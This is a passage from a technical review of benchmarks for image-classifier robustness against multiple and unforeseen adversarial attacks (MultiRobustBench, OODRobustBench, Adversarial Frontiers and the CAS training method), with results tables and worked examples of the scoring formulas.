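For the second experiment, Dai and colleagues trained 18-layer networks for 200 passes through the data and tested a saved copy after every five. The average score generally rose throughout for every training attack, but the worst-case score fell.

The worst-case score falls partly because the network learns to rely on features that an attacker can change. Before training, its predictions are random, so it gets about 10% of the images right even under the strongest attack. With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training, the score dropped quickly during the first 50 passes and then stayed roughly level.

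Elastic caused the decline in the LPIPS-trained networks. Its worst-case ratio fell during training, while the ratios for the other unfamiliar attack types were generally highest at the end. Dai and colleagues then added Elastic attacks of strength 0.7 to the training and used the larger of the Elastic and LPIPS losses. The curves hardly changed, so a lack of Elastic examples does not seem to be the whole problem.

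The ratio for LPIPS itself peaked at about 100 passes, when the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) had already found that, for single attacks, robust accuracy on the test images declines after such a cut, and it recommended stopping early. Stopping early protects the score on the training attack, but here it would have somewhat reduced robustness to other attacks.

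### A million synthetic images

The third experiment trained 18-layer networks with a million additional synthetic images. Each batch contained 150 original images and 350 synthetic ones. The extra data improved the average in every case, as it usually does on RobustBench, but its other effects depended on the attack used in training.

| Trained against | CRind-avg | CRind-worst | Stability constant |
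|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | higher | similar | similar |
| ℓ∞ | higher | similar | lower (better) |
| ℓ2 | higher | lower | lower (better) |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | higher | higher | similar |

Dai and colleagues also report the worst-case ratio within each attack type for the LPIPS-trained networks. The extra images raised this ratio for LPIPS, the three pixel norms and the two JPEG attacks, but lowered it considerably for StAdv and ReColor and did not improve it for Elastic. The six types where it rose make up 120 of the 181 test conditions, so the average can rise even when a model becomes easier to fool with colour shifts or displaced pixels.

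The LPIPS-trained network with synthetic images reached an average score of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call a new record because it exceeds the leaderboard's 67.76. However, they warn that the scores are not directly comparable. Their experiments used weaker attacks than the leaderboard: ten steps of PGD for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and APGD with cross-entropy for ℓ1.

The weaker attacks could account for the whole lead. They affect 60 of the 181 conditions, so inflating the ratios on those 60 by an average of 4.2 points would produce a gap of 1.38 in the overall score. In Croce and Hein's tests, the Unlabeled Data model's accuracy was 2.2 points higher under APGD with cross-entropy than under all four attacks together. If the reference accuracy were 50%, that difference would raise the ratio by 4.4 points.

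### The site since 2023

Dai and colleagues planned to add new defences, stronger attacks and other image datasets. In December 2025 the MultiRobustBench site still had only its two CIFAR-10 tables and the same nine attack types. It had gained at least one defence, E-AT, for a total of at least 17 if the maintainers kept the original 16.

E-AT takes a network that is robust to one norm and briefly trains it further on others, more often using the attacks it is least robust to. Its average score is 52.17, well below the 2023 leaders, but training takes very little compute.

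Later researchers have cited the worst-case result as an unsolved problem. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five gaps in the field. One reason Talluri gives is that testing every combination of attack and strength requires too many resources. The ranking draws on nine sources, including the MultiRobustBench paper, so it is not independent evidence that newer defences still fail. Talluri also tested models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

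### Choosing training attacks with a bandit algorithm

Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to test a new defence, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS). Like E-AT, CAS starts from a robust network and trains it further, but with 21 attacks. Attacking every image in 21 ways would be slow, so CAS picks one attack for each training step.

Training on one attack can undo robustness to another. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on 11 attacks in turn, the round on Gabor noise raised the sum of the 11 accuracies by 71 points, while the JPEG round lowered it by 99. Each figure also depends on the earlier rounds.

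They explain such losses by how far the network's parameters move. Suppose a network has trained on one attack and now trains on a second, which moves its parameters by Δθ. For small moves, the average loss over the two attacks does not rise as long as

‖Δθ‖ < 2 ‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ

Here ∇R is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the second attack's own gradient, and λ measures how sharply the average loss curves. The network can safely move a long way when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, but even a short move can do harm when they are almost at right angles, because cos ψ is then close to zero. Frequent switching between attacks keeps the network from moving too far in any one direction.

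CAS treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options while still learning how rewarding each one is. The reward Rᵥ for an attack v depends on how quickly the loss under v has been falling in recent steps that used v, and on v's estimated effect on the other attacks.

For example, suppose the loss under Snow was 1.5 when CAS last used that attack and is 1.2 when CAS uses it again. In between, CAS trained on Elastic three times and on JPEG once. The improvement is ln(1.5/1.2), or about 0.22. Elastic gets three-quarters of the credit (0.17) and JPEG gets one-quarter (0.06). If the loss under Snow had risen, the two attacks would have shared a penalty instead.

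CAS then gives each attack the score

exp(10 Rᵥ) + √(2 ln N / Nᵥ)

where N is the total number of picks so far and Nᵥ is the number of times it has picked v. The first term favours attacks that have helped, and the second favours attacks it has rarely tried. The chance of picking an attack is proportional to this score times a fixed weight. On CIFAR-10, each of the three norm attacks has a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 has a weight of 1, so the norms would get half the picks if all scores were equal.

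In Wang and colleagues' own tests, CAS took about 2,400 seconds on average, while AVG, which computes every attack at each step, took about 47,200. On CIFAR-10, CAS was only slightly more robust than picking attacks at random with fixed probabilities, with a weighted average accuracy over the 21 attacks of 51.8% compared with 51.4%. Each figure varied by about 0.4 points between runs. The gap was larger on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where CAS scored 57.8% and random picking scored 55.9%.

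### CAS on the benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared CAS with four entries from the official leaderboard, using the same kind of network each time.

| Network | Leaderboard entry | Entry's CRind-avg | CAS's CRind-avg | Entry's petaFLOPs | CAS's petaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | manifold regularization | 58.74 | 61.87 | 39.0 | 28.3 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17 | 51.89 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
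| WideResNet-28-10 | MNG-AC | 63.54 | 61.05 | 621.0 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | PAT | 58.49 | 57.17 | 457.0 | 94.8 |

CAS wins only on ResNet-18, and none of its four scores would have reached the top three in 2023. Its efficiency is a stronger result, since on WideResNet-28-10 it comes within 2.5 points of MNG-AC with about a twelfth of the computation. The paper does not say whether that computation includes training the network that CAS started from.

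The first versions presented CAS as a defence against unforeseen attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the phrase in the subtitle of *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, and a NeurIPS workshop version was titled *Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*. The attacks seem to be unforeseen only for the starting network, since CAS then trains on them. The title of the version published in 2026 no longer includes "unforeseen".

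On MultiRobustBench, most of the test types are familiar to CAS.

| Test type | Among CAS's 21 training attacks? |
|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, Elastic | yes |
| ℓ1-JPEG, ℓ∞-JPEG | one JPEG attack, norm not stated |
| LPIPS | perceptual PGD, one of the two attacks in the test |
| ReColor, StAdv | no |

CAS therefore trains on six or seven of the nine types, depending on how one counts JPEG. Its training limits are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, which cover eight, four and six of the test strengths, respectively. Including the unmodified images, the training covers at least 19 of the 181 conditions, or 10.5%. If it also covered every strength of Elastic, LPIPS and both JPEG types, it would cover 55%.

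This makes the one win less impressive, because manifold regularization was trained only on the unmodified images. The three losses are also to defences trained on far fewer attack types. MNG-AC used three norms, and PAT used only LPIPS.

Another weakness of the comparison is that CAS scores ten points higher on ResNet-18 than on PreAct-ResNet-18, although the two networks are almost the same. That difference is much bigger than any between CAS and a rival. Its clean accuracy also differs by about ten points (73.8% and 83.6%), and in both cases is close to that of the leaderboard entry. The two runs may have started from very different networks, but Wang and colleagues describe the starting network only for PreAct-ResNet-18. They also report only average scores, so it is unknown whether training on Elastic and 20 other attacks raises the worst case above 3.30.

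## OODRobustBench: testing single-threat entries on unforeseen attacks

Running nine attack types at 20 strengths takes a lot of computation. A separate multi-attack ranking would be unnecessary if a model's accuracy against its own training attack predicted its accuracy against the others. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023; final version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) tested whether it does on 706 models, compared with the 16 in MultiRobustBench at its launch.

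### Changing the photographs or changing the attack

"OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the test differs from the training. Li and colleagues use two kinds of difference. One is dataset shift, which changes the images but keeps the same attack. For example, an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model still faces ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, but on images from four other collections with the same classes, or on images with fog, blur and other common corruptions. The ℓ∞-trained models lose 18 percentage points of accuracy on average under this shift, but their new accuracy is easy to predict from their original accuracy because the relationship is almost perfectly linear.

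A threat shift keeps the ordinary test photographs but changes the attack. This is the kind of shift that matters for a multi-attack ranking, and its results are much less regular.

### The models and the six attacks

The collection has 396 CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, 239 CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ2 noise of 0.5, and 56 ImageNet models trained on ℓ∞ noise of 4/255. The remaining 15 were built to resist other attacks or common corruptions. Li and colleagues took 103 models from RobustBench and 84 from other publications, and trained the other 519 themselves, using 20 network designs and four versions of adversarial training. They admitted models under the same three conditions as Croce and colleagues. For the analysis, they dropped models whose clean and robust accuracies add up to less than 110, which left 557.

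OODRobustBench tests every model on six unforeseen attacks. Four have the same limits for every model: ReColor at 0.06, StAdv at 0.05, and the two perceptual attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues, each at an LPIPS distance of 0.5. The limits for the other two depend on the model's training. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models are tested on stronger ℓ∞ noise (12/255) and ℓ2 noise of 0.5, while the ℓ2-trained models and the ImageNet models are tested on ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 and ℓ2 noise of 1.

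The score is the plain average of the six robust accuracies and uses no reference models. MultiRobustBench combines the two perceptual attacks into one type, but OODRobustBench counts them separately, so LPIPS-based attacks make up a third of the score.

OODRobustBench runs each attack at a single strength. This is a concern because *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that one model's lead over another under a data shift can disappear when the shift gets only slightly stronger. The paper studies ordinary shifts, not attacks, but a lead under StAdv at 0.05 could easily disappear at 0.06.

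AutoAttack would have been too slow for the study's 60,700 evaluations. For the ℓp attacks, Li and colleagues used MM5, a minimum-margin attack that tries to make a wrong class score higher than the correct one. It runs about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, and its results on RobustBench's models were generally within half a point of AutoAttack's. The team re-tested two models with larger gaps using a stronger version of MM5. AutoAttack covers only ℓp norms, so this comparison does not show how close the other four attacks come to the worst case.

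### Which attacks the training score predicts

For each group of models and each unforeseen attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict accuracy under that attack from accuracy under the training attack. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, which ranges from 0 (none of it) to 1 (every model lies on the line).

| Unforeseen attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained |
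|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| perceptual PGD | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| average of the six | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

A model's score against one kind of ℓp noise predicts its score against another well. For ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, however, it has almost no value for predicting scores against StAdv, which displaces pixels, or the Lagrangian perceptual attack. Scores for ℓ2-trained models are easier to predict on StAdv and the perceptual attacks but harder to predict on ReColor.

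A low R² can mean that models differ unpredictably or that they hardly differ at all. Much of the poor prediction here occurs because the models hardly differ. For an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy under its training attack, the fitted lines predict 7.1% under perceptual PGD, 5.8% under StAdv and 0.7% under the Lagrangian attack. On ImageNet, the line for the Lagrangian attack is flat and close to zero. Accuracy under the training attack doesn't predict which model will do best on these attacks, but nearly all of them are likely to do badly.

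The R² of 0.84 for the average comes mostly from the attacks that are easy to predict. For ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, a ten-point rise in accuracy under the training attack adds about 28 points to the six predicted accuracies combined, and about 24 of those points come from ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ReColor. ReColor and ℓ2 noise of 0.5 are also milder than the training attack, since a model with 50% accuracy under the training attack should get about 62% under either one. A high correlation with this average is therefore weak evidence of robustness to very different attacks.

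### Extrapolating to a perfect score

Li and colleagues use the lines to estimate how far conventional training can go. Their published figures imply this line for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, where a is accuracy under the training attack and u is average accuracy under the six unforeseen attacks, both in percent:

u = 0.467a + 4.8

Each extra point against the training attack thus brings less than half a point against the others. The estimate takes three steps:

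1. Fit the line to existing models.
2. Imagine a future model that makes no mistakes under its training attack, so that a = 100.
3. Read off the prediction, which is 46.7 + 4.8, or about 52%.

The same steps give 35% for ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models and 52% for ImageNet models. The ℓ2-trained models are tested on ℓ2 noise at twice their training strength, while the ℓ∞-trained ones are tested on ℓ∞ noise at only 1.5 times theirs, so the 35% doesn't mean that ℓ2 training generalises worse.

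The calculation assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data. The best ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model in the collection has a training-attack accuracy of 70.76%, so the last 29 points are extrapolated. The calculation also assumes that future models will be built much like existing ones.

The line for ReColor, one of the six, passes 100% before a reaches 100, where it predicts an impossible accuracy of about 117%. Capping that prediction at 100% lowers the overall limit to roughly 49%. Assuming a = 100 is also doubtful, because the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that no model can score much above 90% against ℓ∞ noise of 8/255. At a = 90, the overall line gives 47%. Both corrections lower the estimate, so the exact figure is uncertain, but pessimism about conventional training seems justified. However, the estimate describes a typical model, and an unusual one can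 score well above it.

### Methods above the line

Li and colleagues define "effective robustness" as a model's measured accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its training-attack score. Four ℓ∞ methods stand out on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy under training attack (%) | Predicted average, unforeseen attacks (%) | Measured average (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
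| hypersphere embedding | 53.84 | 29.98 | 46.20 | +16.22 |
| MMA training | 41.86 | 24.38 | 35.12 | +10.74 |
| adaptive smoothing | 69.50 | 37.30 | 46.71 | +9.41 |
| variation regularization | 49.92 | 28.15 | 34.70 | +6.55 |

Hypersphere embedding rescales the network's features and weights so that only the angles between them determine the class. MMA training chooses a separate attack strength for each training image to push the nearest adversarial example further away. Adaptive smoothing blends the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. Li and colleagues compare these four with models that use standard adversarial training, which fall between 1.3 and 2.8 points below the line.

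Variation regularization is the only one of the four designed for unforeseen attacks, but it has the smallest gain. It also has lower clean accuracy than the standard model it is compared with (72.7% versus 86.5%). The other three had slightly higher accuracy on the training attack than their comparison models, and Li and colleagues suggest them as promising defences against multiple attacks.

The largest gain must come partly from the attacks that defeat most models. Accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 12/255 can't exceed accuracy under 8/255, and no robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, which is 85.14% for hypersphere embedding. Even if that model reached these maximums on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ReColor, it would still need to average 17.7% on StAdv and the two perceptual attacks to reach 46.20%, whereas the lines predict 5%.

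A larger gain is either a real advance or a sign that the attacks worked badly on the model. All three of the larger gains came from methods that change something other than the type of attack used in training. RobustBench's biggest corrections were to models with an unusual component, and adaptive smoothing has one too. MMA training produced one of the two models on which the MM5 and AutoAttack results differed by more than half a point. Li and colleagues did not investigate individual methods in detail, so the gains need to be confirmed with adaptive attacks, especially non-ℓp ones.

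More familiar improvements moved models only a few points relative to the line. A vision transformer trained with TrivialAugment, which applies one random alteration to each training image, was 3.8 points above the line, compared with 0.6 for the same network trained with random cropping. Larger networks fell further below the line. With one training method, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-106-16 raised accuracy under the training attack from 60.9% to 64.8%, but raised average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks only from 33.6% to 33.9%. This fits Dai and colleagues' suspicion that large networks specialise in the attack they train on.

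Models trained directly against non-ℓp attacks are harder to judge because, as Li and colleagues point out, part of their advantage comes from training on some of the test attacks.

### Why the line can't rank the best models

A correlation across hundreds of models depends a lot on the difference between bad and good models. For ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, the line predicts that a model with 70% accuracy under the training attack will beat one with 45% by about 12 points on the unforeseen attacks, which is a fairly safe prediction. But the ten models that score highest under the training attack range from 64.7% to 70.8%, and the line predicts a difference of less than three points between the first and the last. A method that shifts a model by nine points can easily reverse their order.

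Among these ten, the second-ranked model (adaptive smoothing) has the best average on the unforeseen attacks, and the tenth-ranked model has the second best. Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is about 0.4, too low to rule out chance with so few models. Eight of the ten are also 1.0 to 2.4 points below the line, so the trend may already be flattening among the top models.

Li and colleagues checked how the fit changes when they remove weaker models. For ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, they kept only models whose clean and robust accuracies add up to at least 140. R² fell from 0.83 to 0.43 for ReColor and from 0.74 to 0.39 for ℓ2 noise, though it was still 0.83 for stronger ℓ∞ noise. With published models only, R² was 0.02 or less for StAdv and both perceptual attacks.

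The same filter had the opposite effect on ℓ2-trained models, raising R² from 0.33 to 0.74 for StAdv and from 0.52 to 0.91 for ReColor. An ℓ2 table may therefore be a much better guide to unforeseen attacks than an ℓ∞ table, at least among good models. Another possible explanation is that the best ℓ2-trained models resemble each other more, since many come from the same few papers.

Li and colleagues also publish an overall ranking that averages results under the two kinds of shift. Hypersphere embedding ranks 70th under the training attack but third overall, because of its results on the unforeseen attacks. Another model drops from 22nd to 57th because it performs poorly on images with random noise.

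### How far the relation has held up

The 2023 version of the paper reports a strong linear correlation "under many distribution shifts". The abstract of *OODRobustBench* (2024), the conference version, drops that qualification. The R² values support keeping it, because they are low for several of the non-ℓp attacks.

According to the OODRobustBench site, the trend is not obvious, because clean and robust accuracy usually trade off against each other, so a straight line for one does not imply a straight line for the other. The site also contrasts the benchmark with RobustBench's earlier analysis, which found a linear relation for three dataset shifts using 39 models of similar design. OODRobustBench's larger collection includes more varied networks, but its training methods are less varied than its size suggests, since nearly three-quarters of the models come from the team's own runs with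 four versions of adversarial training.

No later study seems to have refitted the line with newer models, such as the 2024 record holder on RobustBench. Some other work is consistent with the finding about norms. E-AT relies on robustness carrying over from one norm to another, and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes E-AT's central result as achieving robustness to a union of ℓp attacks by training on just ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

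The clearest evidence against relying on the trend comes from earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who found on ImageNet-100 that stronger ℓ∞ training can raise a model's score against ℓ∞ noise while lowering its average score against unforeseen attacks. This can happen even if the two scores are positively correlated across many different models. A developer who raises a model's single-threat score by training harder against that threat therefore can't count on its unforeseen-attack score rising as the trend predicts.

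## Adversarial Frontiers: ranking over whole strength curves

OODRobustBench and RobustBench both run each attack at one strength. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues released Adversarial Frontiers, a benchmark that ranks models by their accuracy over a range of attack strengths. It has separate rankings for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change.

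### Measuring the smallest successful change

AutoAttack starts from a fixed ε and looks for any change within it that fools the model. A minimum-norm attack, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) defines it, looks for the smallest change that does so. The result is one distance per image, and the distances for all the test images give the model's accuracy at every strength:

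ρ(ε) = share of test images whose distance is greater than ε

Images that the model gets wrong without any attack have a distance of 0, so the curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows.

The attack has to find a suitable ε for each image. Scionis and colleagues adapted AutoAttack's APGD to do this, and call the result APGDmin. It estimates from the gradient how far the image is from a wrong answer, and uses that distance as the starting ε. It then shrinks ε towards the size of the smallest successful change so far after each success, and enlarges it after each failure. These adjustments get smaller during the run.

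### The attack frontier

A better attack might find a smaller change, so each distance is an upper bound. To tighten this bound, Scionis and colleagues use seven minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest distance any of them finds for each image. The curve based on these distances is the attack frontier.

*AttackBench* (2024) introduced a score for comparing a single attack against this frontier. Papers on new attacks had compared them with older ones under different set-ups and amounts of computation, so AttackBench gives every attack the same computation limit. Its score, the Attack Optimality Index, is the area an attack removes from under the accuracy curve, divided by the area the frontier removes.

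In this invented example, two attacks are run on three images that the model classifies correctly when unmodified. The frontier reaches zero accuracy at ε = 0.8, so the last column gives the total amount by which the distances fall below 0.8.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Attack 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Frontier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

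Each attack scores 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, but together they score 100%. So a combination of attacks can score much higher than the best single attack in it.

### Choosing attacks under a query budget

Running the whole pool on every new model would be expensive, especially since most attacks can also start from five random points and all of them can aim at each of nine wrong classes. Scionis and colleagues count cost in queries, where each forward or backward pass through the model is one query, and allow at most 1,000 per run. They then choose a cheaper combination step by step:

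1. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
2. Consider raising the allowance of each run to a higher multiple of 100.
3. Calculate how much each increase would improve the average Attack Optimality Index, and divide by the number of queries it adds.
4. Make the increase with the best ratio, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

For example, 100 extra queries that add 0.2 points are a better choice than 500 that add 0.5. This method is greedy. It takes the best available step each time, so it may miss the best overall combination.

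The benchmark has budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. For ℓ∞, the smallest budget is split into 800 queries of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, 800 of APGDmin with cross-entropy, and 2,400 of APGDmin with the DLR loss. Each larger budget extends the one below it, so a user can resume a run instead of starting again.

This can save work when comparing a new defence with an established one. More queries can only lower a curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, there is no need to query the new model further.

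Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 models and checked them on 13 others. The average Attack Optimality Index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the choices do not seem to depend on particular models. At the standard strengths, the 12,000-query version was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models for ℓ1, all 13 for ℓ2, and 5 for ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, the models' accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack used at most 6,691 queries. The new combinations are therefore a clear improvement for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞, the norm that researchers test most.

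The combinations do better in a comparison of whole curves, where they match or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models even for ℓ∞. But AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten strengths and drew straight lines between the results. The frontier in that comparison also comes from the same pool as the combinations.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models, Scionis and colleagues build a second frontier. For each image they find the model with the largest distance, and they use these distances to draw the defence frontier. It shows how robust an imaginary system would be if it could always pick the best model for each image. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI), expressed here as a percentage, is

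DOI = 100 × (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier)

The area under a curve is simply the average distance, because each image counts as correct from zero up to its own distance. This makes the DOI easy to calculate by hand. Suppose two models have these ℓ2 distances on four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
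| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 63 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 84 |
| Defence frontier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 100 |

Model A gets every image right at ε = 0.5 and none right at ε = 1, while model B gets half right at both. Model B has the higher DOI because its distances on images 3 and 4 are so large.

A third model, C, has a distance of 2.0 on image 1 and gets the other three images wrong even without an attack. Adding it raises the frontier's average to 1.30, which lowers model A's DOI to 46 and model B's to 62, although neither model has changed. Model C scores 38.

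The frontier can change when new models are added, whereas MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio uses fixed reference models. This change can't reorder existing models within one norm, since all their averages are divided by the same number. But if DOIs were averaged over several norms, a new model that raised one frontier would reduce that norm's influence on the result. Scionis and colleagues limit the problem by publishing a fixed pool for comparing new defences.

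The DOI does not require choosing an ε, but it still depends on a judgement about strengths, because it weights them all equally up to the point where the frontier reaches zero. Under ℓ∞ that range extends well past 8/255, a strength that already seems too high for some images. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

### How much the order changes

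The benchmark covers 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, many of them from RobustBench. It tests each model under all four norms on 1,000 images. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

Scionis and colleagues first ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because models rank by clean accuracy when ε is close to zero, and almost all of them fail when ε is very large. They observed only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross above the standard strength, which suggests that much of the ℓ∞ reordering happens under weaker attacks.

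The ℓ2 results include a more striking reversal, between two CIFAR-10 models labelled C19 and C9. At the standard strength of ε = 0.5, C19 has 70.3% accuracy and C9 has 58.9%. But their curves cross at a higher ε, and C9 has a slightly higher DOI, the score for the whole curve (60.4 to 59.5).

Changing the norm has an even larger effect. These are the DOIs of six CIFAR-10 models with the full budget:

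| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| C7 | ℓ∞ | 37.7 | 29.1 | 57.9 | 75.2 |

The top-ranked model under each norm was trained against that norm. Models trained against ℓ∞ take the first 11 places under ℓ∞, but none is in the top six under ℓ1. The ℓ∞ leader, C6, ranks 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

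C6 and C7 both come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and their ℓ∞ accuracies closely match RobustBench's entries for a WideResNet-70-16 and an 18-layer network, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. The larger network has a much higher DOI under ℓ∞ but a lower one under the other three norms. This fits Dai and colleagues' suspicion that large networks specialise in the attack they train on. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the result, since both networks were trained with so many images.

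The ImageNet rankings agree much more closely. Three models from one paper are in the top four under every norm. But all ten ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞, so the pool has no specialists in other norms that could outrank these three.

### Three models at the standard strengths

The accuracies below use the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

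| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 | 45.7 | 7.8 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 | 45.1 | 36.0 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 43.6 |

C6 and C9 are almost tied on the average, but an attacker who can use ℓ1 noise defeats C6 on more than nine images in ten. C11 trained against ℓ2 alone, yet it beats C9 under all three of the norms that C9 trained against. (C9 does have the higher DOI under ℓ0.)

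The models differ in more than the norms they were trained against, so their results don't show that training against several norms is a waste of effort. C6 is a much larger network than the other two. C9 comes from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, who trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10's ordinary images. C11 also has 18 layers, but it was probably trained on more data. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who made it, used either synthetic images or extra photographs for the 18-layer networks that RobustBench lists in its ℓ∞ table, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* counts them among the researchers who trained on generated images.

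C9 may not be Maini and colleagues' best model either. They reported 47.0% union accuracy for their MSD model. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, re-tested it with stronger attacks and found 41.4%. Its accuracies were 46.5% for ℓ1, 64.5% for ℓ2 and 43.1% for ℓ∞, each at least five points above C9's. C11 would score lower than the MSD model on ℓ1 and about the same on ℓ∞.

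Croce and Hein also ran a fairer test of the training attacks. They trained the same 18-layer network on the same data in several ways, with these results:

| Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 6.3 | 59.7 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 25.3 | 68.7 | 27.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (MSD) | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 53.4 | 43.9 |

With the same network and data, training on all three norms more than doubles the union accuracy of ℓ2 training and lowers ℓ2 accuracy by less than three points. C11's lead over C9 therefore reflects its data and training method more than the merits of ℓ2 training.

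Weakness against one norm can also be quick to fix. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, with accuracies much like C6's, using E-AT for three passes through the data. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. But its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%, so the improved model would drop far down an ℓ∞ table.

### The missing combined ranking

Scionis and colleagues publish no overall ranking across norms. The same three CIFAR-10 models lead whether we rank by the average of each model's four DOIs or by the lowest, but their order changes. Averaging puts C8 first with 65.6, followed by C11 with 62.7 and C9 with 57.7. Ranking by the lowest DOI puts C11 first with 50.1, followed by C9 with 45.6 and C8 with 43.3.

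The four norms in an equal average are also not independent tests, because some of what an ℓ2 score measures is already in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ scores. Croce and Hein point to a geometric result about linear classifiers, whose decision boundaries are flat. If no ℓ1 change up to 12 and no ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 crosses a flat boundary, no weighted average of such changes does either. On CIFAR-10, those averages include every ℓ2 change up to about 0.62, above the usual limit of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but the result seems to hold approximately for them. An 18-layer network trained with E-AT, which uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, had 66.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, slightly more than the network trained with MSD.

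### Attacks and defences outside the pool

All the attacks in the pool are white-box and follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could get an inflated DOI. Such a defence could also raise the defence frontier and so lower every other model's score. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases, but Adversarial Frontiers has no equivalent, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't evaluate gradient-masking defences faithfully.

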